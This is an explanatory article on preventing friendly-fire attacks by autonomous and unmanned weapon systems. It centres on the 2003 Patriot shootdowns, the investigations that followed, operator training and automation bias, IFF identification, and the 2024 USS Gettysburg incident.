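# Preventing accidental attacks on friendly forces by autonomous and unmanned weapon systems

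## What counts as an accidental attack on friendly forces

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is an attack by a military force on its own or allied personnel or equipment, either in the mistaken belief that they are hostile or through a malfunction. It is much older than computers, but machines now do more of the work of finding and attacking targets. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, begins its history with an American torpedo from 1943 that homed in on the sound of German submarines. By the 1980s the US Army had the Patriot air-defence system and the US Navy had Aegis, both of which have a mode in which they can fire without waiting for a human command. Unmanned systems, meaning vehicles and weapons with no crew aboard, are sometimes the source of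 friendly fire and sometimes its target.

Autonomous and unmanned weapons can launch within seconds of a wrong reading, so a person has only those seconds to catch the mistake. Armed forces try to prevent such mistakes with identification equipment, engineering, doctrine (the rules on who may fire at what, and where) and human operators who can step in.

### Fratricide and unintended engagement

Official definitions of fratricide differ on who or what can be a victim. The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command definition, as given in Stars and Stripes' *US military wants to stop friendly fire* (2003), requires that someone use friendly weapons "with the intent to kill the enemy or destroy his equipment or facilities" and that this cause unforeseen death or injury to friendly personnel. It therefore excludes the destruction of an empty truck or a drone. An older Army field manual, FM 71-2,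 also counted neutral and noncombatant victims, but later usage has mostly been limited to friendly ones. *Fratricide Avoidance*, an appendix to an Army manual for military police, keeps the intent to hit an enemy and adds damage to friendly equipment.

The US Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) gives the broadest current American definition of friendly fire. The definition covers people whom US or friendly forces mistakenly or accidentally kill or wound in action while fighting an enemy or firing at what they think is one. It also covers incidents that damage or destroy only military property.

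Definitions differ on whether accidents count. The encyclopedia article *Friendly Fire* excludes "true accidents", yet lists mechanical defects among the immediate causes. A sensible reading is that a defective shell that falls short during a battle counts, but a rifle that goes off in the barracks does not. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Not So Friendly Fire*, a study of Australia's experience in Vietnam, would count the rifle too, as "military–industrial fratricide", in which friendly personnel harm each other with no enemy involved. It argues that armed forces choose narrow definitions and so hide how often, and why, they hurt their own people.

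Policy on automated weapons uses another term, "unintended engagements". The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, is meant to reduce these and defines them as US attacks on "persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets", including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The definition names neither friendly forces nor civilians, but it covers both because no commander means to attack them. "Objects" is broad enough to include an unoccupied vehicle or a drone.

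Everyone seems to read the definition as including mistakes about identity. CNAS calls misidentification the biggest cause of unintended engagements in combat, which makes sense only if the term covers such mistakes. Read strictly, the definition fits a missile that strays better than a pilot who fires at a vehicle he mistakes for an enemy tank, because the pilot did intend to hit that vehicle.

Fratricide is therefore one part of a larger category, and the other large part is harm to civilians. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, found that fratricide is easier to prevent, partly because friendly units, unlike civilians, can carry equipment that identifies them and share their positions.

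### From detection to firing

Soldiers call the steps of an engagement the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the kill chain. Suppose an air-defence battery is guarding an airfield when a friendly jet returns, flying low and fast, with some of its electronics broken in combat.

The battery's radar first detects an echo. Its computer then joins successive echoes into a track, the record of one moving object with its position, speed and assigned identity. Identification can already fail at this stage. Another radar's track may label the jet as friendly, but if the battery's computer fails to match the two tracks, its own track won't receive that label. According to CNA, this happened in one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, when an airborne early-warning aircraft was reporting two Navy jets as friendly while the Patriot battery listed them as unknown.

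The computer next classifies the object by comparing its speed, height and course with stored profiles for aircraft and various missiles. A jet diving towards the airfield may fit a missile's profile better than an aircraft's. Mistaking the jet for a missile is dangerous for the pilot, because an operator who believes a missile is coming in has no reason to ask whether it might be a friendly aircraft.

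Identification classifies an object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Identification friend or foe (IFF) uses a coded radio signal, to which a radio on friendly aircraft, called a transponder, replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence does not prove that it is hostile, since the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Combat identification is the wider process, which combines IFF with flight plans, agreed air corridors, the object's behaviour and reports from other units. Our jet does not reply because its electronics are damaged, and if nobody has told the battery to expect it, the battery has little other evidence to identify it.

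Then a person or the system itself selects the track as a target, and the battery fires. A missile that searches for its target in flight may still hit a friendly aircraft near the intended target.

The operator at the last step of this sequence usually has a symbol and a label on a screen, and the label reflects every mistake made at earlier steps.

### What the human does

Weapons are usually sorted by which of these steps a person performs. The table follows the definitions in Directive 3000.09, with examples mostly from CNAS.

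| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | What a person can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | The operator, from a distance | Steer away or hold fire while the link works | Armed drone with a pilot on the ground |
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, though the weapon may detect, track and identify | Often nothing once the munition is on its way | AIM-9 heat-seeking missile |
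| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and stop an engagement in time | Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon, within limits that people set beforehand | Nothing, unless the design includes a link | CAPTOR, an anchored torpedo launcher |

The first row, remote operation, describes where the operator sits, while the other rows describe who selects the target. A drone with a pilot on the ground can therefore carry semi-autonomous missiles. "Unmanned" and "autonomous" mean different things, although news reports often use them interchangeably.

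The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is smaller than it looks. Under the directive, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The group must be a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, for example, and not a model of tank. This matters for fratricide because both sides in a war may use the same model. The Department of Defense also classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, even though no one controls them after launch. The crew must fire them so that only the intended targets are likely to be inside the area the missile's seeker covers when it switches on. This procedure does not protect a friendly vehicle that drives into that area.

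CNAS defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that a person activates after choosing the target, and an autonomous weapon as one that selects the target itself after a person activates it. CNAS acknowledges that autonomous weapons carry a higher risk of hitting friends, allies or noncombatants, and describes two ways the US military has dealt with that risk. The CAPTOR mine, which the Navy fielded in 1979, lay in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and kept out. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for hunting missile launchers, was designed to search 62 square miles by itself for anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon declined to field it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the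 search area or duration increased.

Supervised weapons matter most for air defence. Their automatic modes are meant for raids with too many targets for people to handle one at a time. CNAS notes that Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. It is harder to determine whether an operator can make that switch in time.

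*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls the American definition the "standard view" and finds much the same idea at the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition is broad enough to include missile interceptors and landmines, though the directive exempts mines from its rules. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry used a narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In 2026 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems that requires the capability to engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. The paper objects that this is still too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. For fratricide, the broad American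 definition is more useful, because a weapon built to attack only objects can bring down a friendly aircraft with its crew aboard.

### Four ways it goes wrong

Misidentification is the familiar cause of these attacks. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, two American A-10 pilots mistook two armoured vehicles of the British Royal Regiment of Fusiliers for Iraqi T-55 tanks and attacked them, killing nine soldiers and wounding twelve, according to Stars and Stripes. CNA describes a similar attack near Basra on 28 March 2003. A-10 pilots saw orange on a convoy and rightly suspected that it might be one of the panels that mark friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who wrongly replied that no friendly forces were near. The pilots then decided that the orange must be rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked, killing one British soldier.

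In other cases the attacker knows what he wants to hit but sends the weapon to the wrong place. Citizendium's *Fratricide (military)* describes an American soldier near Kandahar, early in the Afghanistan war, who measured the position of a Taliban target with a GPS device. The battery died before he could send the coordinates. When he changed it, the device restarted showing its own position, which he sent. The bombs hit the headquarters of an allied Afghan force and the US Special Forces with it. Citizendium is a wiki, so its figure of 30 dead needs some caution, but the mechanism is clear enough. An IFF set would not have helped, because nobody was in doubt about who the target was. *Unintentional Air Strikes during Dynamic Operations*, from JAPCC, a NATO centre for air power, gives a simpler example in which an aircrew attacked a building that looked like the right one.

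The two causes can combine when a mistake about where friendly forces are leads to a mistake about who is being attacked. At Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003, a Marine company under fire called for air support without knowing that a sister company had already crossed the bridge to the north. The company told the A-10 pilots that no friendly forces were there. The aircraft made at least eight attacks, and CNA estimates that American fire killed at least ten Marines.

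A malfunction occurs when hardware or software departs from its design, such as when a fin jams or a line of code sends a missile the wrong way. The Department of Defense prefers the broader word "failure", which includes human error, poor interaction between person and machine, and situations nobody foresaw. The broader word also covers cases where every component works as the engineers built it. For example, if a computer classifies a friendly jet as a missile because the jet matches the stored profile, the fault is in the profile.

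Loss of control is different because an enemy can cause it deliberately. Jamming blocks the radio link between a drone and its operator. Spoofing feeds a weapon false signals, such as a false position, and an intruder in the software may be able to give it orders. The directive lists all of these among the causes of failure. Under the Army's older definition, though, an attack by a weapon that an enemy had taken over electronically and turned on its owners would not count as fratricide, because no friendly soldier employed the weapon against an enemy. It would still be an unintended engagement.

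### The victims, and one count of them

The victim may be a soldier on the ground, a crewed aircraft or one of the force's own drones. Under the Department of Defense's mishap rules, the loss of a drone to friendly fire counts as friendly fire. A destroyed crewed aircraft is automatically a Class A mishap, the most serious class, but a destroyed drone is Class A only if it meets a threshold of cost or injury. Most cheap drones will fall below that threshold, so figures on drone losses are likely to be poorer than figures on human casualties.

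In the major combat phase of the Iraq war in 2003, CNA attributes 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 percent, to fratricide. The count covers only Americans, so it excludes the British soldier who died near Basra, and it leaves out equipment. CNA does not specify whether "casualties" means deaths. The Department of Defense's *DoD Personnel Casualty Matters, Policies, and Procedures* (2008) applies the word to the dead, the missing, the ill and the injured. CNA's figure probably refers to deaths, because a total of only 109 casualties in that broader sense would be very hard to believe for an invasion.

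If the 19 losses include the ten Marines at Nasiriyah, that incident accounts for more than half of them. Removing those ten from both numbers lowers the share to 9 of 99, about 9 percent. The share also depends on the enemy, because the same 19 losses would have been a smaller percentage against an army that fought harder. It is good evidence that fratricide was a serious part of American losses in that war, but a poor guide to the general rate. It is also weak evidence about the role of automation. CNA describes three incidents from that campaign in detail, and the weapon was a piloted A-10 in two of them and a Patriot in the third.

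## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. These are the best-documented attacks by a highly automated weapon on its own side. The Royal Air Force, the US Army and US Central Command all investigated, a panel of Pentagon advisers reviewed the evidence, and an Army psychologist spent several years working out how the Army had come to shoot down friendly aircraft. The US government classified much of what the American investigators wrote, and the published accounts differ on some important points.

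### Missile defence in crowded airspace

Patriot batteries were used in this war to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot units, and four allies deployed another 22. The batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

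The automatic mode that crews relied on took its firing logic from Safeguard, according to an engineer at the contractor whose account Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars*. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Safeguard was an American system from the early 1970s for stopping a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where a computer is more likely to mistake one object for another.

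Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which it waits for an operator's permission to fire. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army was so pleased with the results that it came to depend on that mode. Hawley heard of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but only as anecdotes. In 1992 he wrote a paper urging caution, but he says he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

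### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, gives the fullest account of the Tornado's loss. The jet was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had tested its IFF before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches on the way home. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), the pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet.

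A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. The descending jet matched the computer's profile for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and the missile killed both men in the jet instantly.

The board concluded that the jet's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. It found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning. A crew could follow the procedure for returning without IFF only if it knew about the fault. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had reported nothing wrong.

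The battery had an IFF problem too, because it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that coalition aircraft used alongside the encrypted Mode 4. The board thought this made the accident more likely, but that would be true only if the Tornado's fault had left Mode 1 working. A transponder without power would presumably not have replied in either mode.

The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was selecting its own targets. The board believed the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.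 The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, covering missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and adds that if the crew had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different periods, such as the whole episode and its last stage. The one-minute figure is better supported, because the RAF board had statements from American witnesses, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing in a sentence about ballistic missiles. A minute would have been long enough to look for other evidence, but this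 crew had no quick way of getting any.

### The F/A-18

By 2 April, Patriot batteries had moved north into central Iraq to protect advancing troops from threatened chemical attacks. Two F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after bombing targets in Baghdad. While trying to avoid Iraqi missile sites, they flew over a Patriot battalion near Karbala. An American E-3 early-warning aircraft was reporting the two jets as friendly, while Patriot listed them as unknown. According to CNA, Patriot then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area the battalion was defending.

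The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which reports Central Command's published summary, describes how the mistake spread. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command post, which labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected the same thing and concluded that it was the target. Operators at each of the three sites became more confident because the other two agreed.

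In the Post's account, the command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the launch was unintended. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before anyone fired, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until a crew made a launcher ready. On 2 April the tactical director, who ran the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. CNA likewise reports that the operator ordered the firing units into operate mode and the system attacked a few seconds later.

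If Hawley is right, the new safeguard helped cause the second shootdown. Commanders had added a step to give people time to think, but completing it fired the missile.

The sources also disagree about what the radar was tracking. CNA, Central Command and Hawley's 2007 account say that Patriot tracked a real jet and misclassified it. In 2017, Hawley wrote instead that radar interference had produced a false missile track. In this account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the supposed target, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

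Whether the track was false matters for prevention. A false track would not reply to an IFF query, even if the jet's own transponder was working, and the E-3's "friendly" label would have belonged to a different track. Agreement between two batteries would also be poor confirmation if the same interference affected both radars. If the track was false, a way of recognising false tracks would have helped more than better identification of the F/A-18.

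### The attack on a Patriot battery, and the 18 percent

The Defense Science Board's public summary also reports, in a single sentence, a third fratricide incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that it mistook for an enemy missile site. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* counted the F/A-18 shootdown as the third known time in the war that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. If that count includes the attack on the battery, the battery may have misidentified the aircraft first, but the Board does not mention such a misidentification.

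The best-known figure from these events is that 18 percent of Patriot engagements were fratricides. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army considered the fratricide rate unacceptable and asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate.

The 18 percent figure rests on very few events. With one shootdown fewer it would have been 10 percent, and with one more it would have been 25 percent. It also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had successfully engaged 98 of them and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the rate would have been 2 percent. The figure is the share of American Patriot engagements that were against friendly aircraft. The risk to a pilot on any one flight was far smaller, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board counts 41,000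 coalition flights, which works out to about one shootdown per 20,000 flights.

### What the Defense Science Board and the RAF found

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. The first was in Mode 4 IFF, which the board said "performed very poorly". This did not surprise the board, because many training exercises had shown the same problem, but it was puzzled that nobody had ever found the support for a thorough repair. It wanted the system repaired and safe corridors set up for returning aircraft.

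The second shortfall the Board identified was the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. It found that the links and software for routinely exchanging data and matching tracks between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the early-warning aircraft were "simply not there", although people tended to assume they were. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

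The Board's third criticism was of how the Army operated Patriot. The system was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust its software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine missiles in 30 days, and many friendly aircraft were flying. The Board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

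The RAF board examined many of the same issues but listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. They included British procedures for returning to Ali Al Salem that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. On the American side, the board criticised rules of engagement that did too little to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence, and training that taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system but did not focus on recognising false alarms.

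The board did not blame the Patriot crew, who had followed their rules. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". He gave the broken IFF, the broad missile criteria and the rules of engagement as examples, but left out the training, the missing communications equipment and the RAF's own route planning. The Register (2004) quoted a harsher description, "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology". The board's summary supports the claim about reliance on technology, but it describes the crew as fully trained and criticises the content of their training.

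### How the Army got there

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, wanted to know how his branch had reached a point where the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than get another detailed analysis of the incidents themselves. In an email he described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004 Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

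Hawley traces the result to a chain of causes that began with "undisciplined automation", by which he means that designers automated tasks without considering the effect on the remaining operators. Operators had to do whatever the computer could not, but almost nobody had worked out what those tasks were, whether a person could do them or how to train for them.

A series of operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and neither training nor operating procedures accounted for it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. After 1991 the air-defence branch taught crews to trust the system without question, and let them keep believing that it would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

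Training made this worse. The branch taught crews to fight air battles much as it taught them to set up the equipment, as a routine to master, and it put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training. Hawley argues that by the time the war began, these conditions had made automation bias likely, meaning that operators would accept the computer's output without checking it against other evidence.

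The known fault is the best-supported part of this chain, because the tests had recorded it. The last step, from the branch's culture to what particular operators were thinking, is harder to establish. Hawley meant the chain as a broad explanation and did not reconstruct what each operator looked at. Crews with the same training also dealt successfully with nine real missiles, so trusting the computer was usually the right decision. Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992, which gave him some stake in the answer, but he is just as hard on his own profession. Human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot for 20 years, and when they found problems, they let others dismiss the problems as training issues to fix later, though most were never fixed.

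*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis, covers only the Tornado. It examines what each level of command, from the battery up to the combined headquarters in Qatar, could have done to prevent the shootdown. Its most useful finding concerns the battalion headquarters, which let the battery operate with Mode 4 as its only means of identifying aircraft because the troops at Camp Doha in Kuwait needed protection from missiles. Even without a data link, the battalion could have sent narrower missile criteria by voice for the crew to type in.

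McCarthy also notes that the air and land commands had exchanged liaison officers, yet neither seems to have known enough about what the other was doing. This part of the analysis is more speculative, because McCarthy worked from the published British and American summaries and often infers that a headquarters failed from the fact that the accident happened.

### Operator, software or organisation

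McCarthy refuses on principle to assign blame, but the American military considered punishing people. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because, in its view, there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was obvious hindsight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, without giving details, that the investigation had found violations of standard launch procedures. But Central Command's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". These accounts are compatible if a more senior officer rejected the board's recommendation.

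The case against the operator is stronger for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules and had almost no information that could have shown that the computer was wrong. In the F/A-18 case, CNA found that information showing the jets were friendly was available, but that the operator had not been monitoring it and had not examined the track before giving the order. If the track was false, the operator would also have had to realise that the supposed missile did not exist.

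Besides the operator's role, CNA lists earlier decisions that could have prevented the shootdown, including where commanders placed the batteries and their failure to set up corridors for returning aircraft. The E-3 crew was not working with the batteries to build a common picture of the airspace. Patriot operators did not compare their own data with other sources, which CNA attributes to training and doctrine that did not emphasise doing so.

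The organisational explanation is the most convincing one. Patriot batteries were involved in the same kind of mistake twice within a fortnight, at sites in Kuwait and central Iraq, and the second came after commanders had added a precaution. A careless operator could explain one shootdown, but the two together are easier to explain by what the sites had in common, which was software with a known weakness and crews the Army had taught not to expect it.

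### What changed, and what had not by 2017

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask permission, so in practice the order removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

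The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a control authority check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The Army's main software response was a package called Post-Deployment Build 6, which it tested in 2006. The test also included a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The command post was meant to ensure that engagements were no longer left to two people in a van. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports that fratricides were still far too frequent, as were the conditions that had led to them in Iraq, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections.

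Crews had also completed the scheduled training events for the test without reaching the required performance. The Army's evaluation centre concluded that the existing training standard did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the new software. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly ignored these problems.

He reported some progress by 2017. The Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and had accepted that Patriot is not always right, which he considered perhaps the most important change. Training covered incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications.

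Much of what Hawley had recommended had still not happened. Courses were not substantially longer, and most of the new material was added to the old curriculum. Soldiers moved on to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of software upgrades, operators still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when they faced something they had not trained for. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. These are Hawley's views, not the Army's, but few people had studied Patriot's operators for as long.

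In 2025, Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describing the tactical director there as a first lieutenant aged 25 or 26. Caine also spoke of soldiers who had deployed to the Middle East repeatedly, so the crews were not necessarily inexperienced, but those deployments may not have given them the practice with confusing tracks that Hawley wanted.

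## How a weapon tells friend from enemy

Armed forces identify aircraft and vehicles partly by electronics and partly by agreed rules, such as treating every aircraft in a certain strip of sky as friendly. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an Army lessons-learned briefing rated electronic identification "low reliability" and urged units to use agreed rules too, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. Most of these methods are much better at confirming that something is friendly than that it is hostile.

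### The coded question and its reply

An IFF set on the ground or on a ship transmits an encrypted challenge. If an aircraft's transponder holds the current key, it computes and transmits the matching reply. The set checks the reply and uses it to measure the aircraft's direction and distance. The weapon's computer then labels the radar track at that position as friendly.

An enemy without the key cannot produce the right reply, so a valid reply is strong evidence of a friend. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy. The transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code, or jamming may have blocked the challenge or the reply. An airliner cannot answer an encrypted military challenge because it does not carry the key.

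Friendly radars can also stop a transponder from replying by querying it too often. The Army briefing noted that requests had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier tests and exercises. Each extra battery that queries a jet therefore slightly raises the chance that one of the batteries gets no reply.

Defense Daily's *Raytheon Preparing Military Aircraft for IFF Mode 5 Mandate by Next June* (2019) dates Mode 4, the encrypted mode that performed so badly in 2003, to the mid-1950s. According to Armada International, a defence magazine, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a replacement in 1995, and NATO members committed to that replacement, Mode 5, in 2002. Mode 5 has a new signal and newer encryption, which should make it harder to jam or imitate. It also delays each reply by a small random interval, so that replies from two jets flying close together are less likely to arrive at almost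 the same moment and garble each other.

Mode 5 does not help an aircraft whose transponder has lost power, as the Tornado's probably had. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, describes Mode 5 as a "cooperative" system, which means it can identify only aircraft that carry the equipment and reply.

The changeover from Mode 4 to Mode 5 was slow. American planners wanted a first usable capability in 2014 and a full one by fiscal year 2020. NATO and the US authorities set a deadline of 30 June 2020 for the switch. A year after that deadline, ASDNews' *Hensoldt Modernises German Air Force Identification Systems* (2021) reported that all NATO countries were still converting. The article promotes a manufacturer of the equipment, so it is weak evidence of how far each country had got.

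Each American service had started its own Mode 5 programme, and DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* warned that some of the resulting equipment might not work together and "may be ineffective in preventing fratricide". DOT&E later reported false targets, swapped tracks and reliability below the required level. A two-week exercise with American and allied equipment eased some of these concerns. In 2014, however, DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)* reported deficiencies when Patriot and Aegis sent the challenges, and left the details to a classified assessment. Working IFF matters most for those two systems because they are the ones with automatic firing modes.

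Patriot's next software version was supposed to improve Mode 5, but it queried aircraft too often and performed worse than the previous version, according to DOT&E's 2016 report *Patriot*. The Army changed the software again but had not yet verified the fix in operational testing.

### Mode 5 aboard the USS Gettysburg

The best recent evidence on Mode 5 in combat comes from the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit it, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The jets had appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and its crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*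 (2025). Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing such missiles at the ships.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators found the cruiser's IFF had failed intermittently. Sometimes the display showed old data or no Mode 5 data, and sometimes the IFF data did not match the tracks that the ships were sharing. Several crew members reported that faults were frequent, but those on watch at the time of the shootdown did not know that IFF was not working.

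A crew that mistakenly believes its IFF is working will treat a missing reply as evidence that the aircraft is hostile, whereas it would ignore the missing reply if it knew the system was down.

A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions neither the wider software problem nor the spending. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. The investigators held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing. Public documents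 do not show whether the software fault was related to the Aegis deficiencies of 2014.

### Position reports and track matching

Friendly units can also report their own positions. Link 16, a military data link, carries these reports between ships and aircraft, and Blue Force Tracking systems do the same for ground forces. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes software that alerts commanders of small army units and robot teams to danger. The paper treats friendly positions as trustworthy and accurate to within GPS error, but describes enemy data, which come from sensor networks, as "highly uncertain".

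This works only while position reports keep arriving, because in one minute a vehicle at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres and a jet at 900 km/h travels 15 kilometres. A friendly unit may also be missing from the map because it has no tracking device or no radio contact, so a missing position report is as ambiguous as a missing IFF reply. According to the 2003 Army briefing, some units did not have continuous access to the shared air picture.

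On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, Link 16 was down for about three hours, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). It came back more than two hours before the cruiser fired, so the outage alone does not explain the mistake. The investigators also listed a fault in the position reports that Link 16 carries.

A report helps only if the battery's computer attaches it to the right track. In a simple version, the computer estimates where the reported aircraft should be now, compares that position with its own tracks, and joins two records if they agree within some tolerance. Suppose an early-warning aircraft reports a friendly jet flying at 250 metres per second, and the report arrives eight seconds late. If the computer does not correct for the delay, the reported position will be two kilometres behind the jet. With a tolerance of one kilometre, the computer will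 not match the report to the jet, which will stay "unknown". With a tolerance of five kilometres, it probably will, but it could also attach the friendly label to an enemy missile nearby.

Weapons also differ in how they do the matching. Philip Coyle, who used to run the Pentagon's testing office, wrote in 1995 that recent test problems came partly from services using different message formats, terminology and matching algorithms. The Defense Science Board described much the same problem ten years later.

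A computer can also match a false track. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested that batteries placed close together had picked up each other's radar signals. This could have created false targets, which the computers then matched to real aircraft nearby. He also noted that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the jets. His theory resembles Hawley's later account of the F/A-18 shootdown, but Postol was not part of the investigations. The theory is less useful for the Tornado, because the RAF board had a simpler explanation, that the computer had tracked a real jet that fitted an overly broad missile profile.

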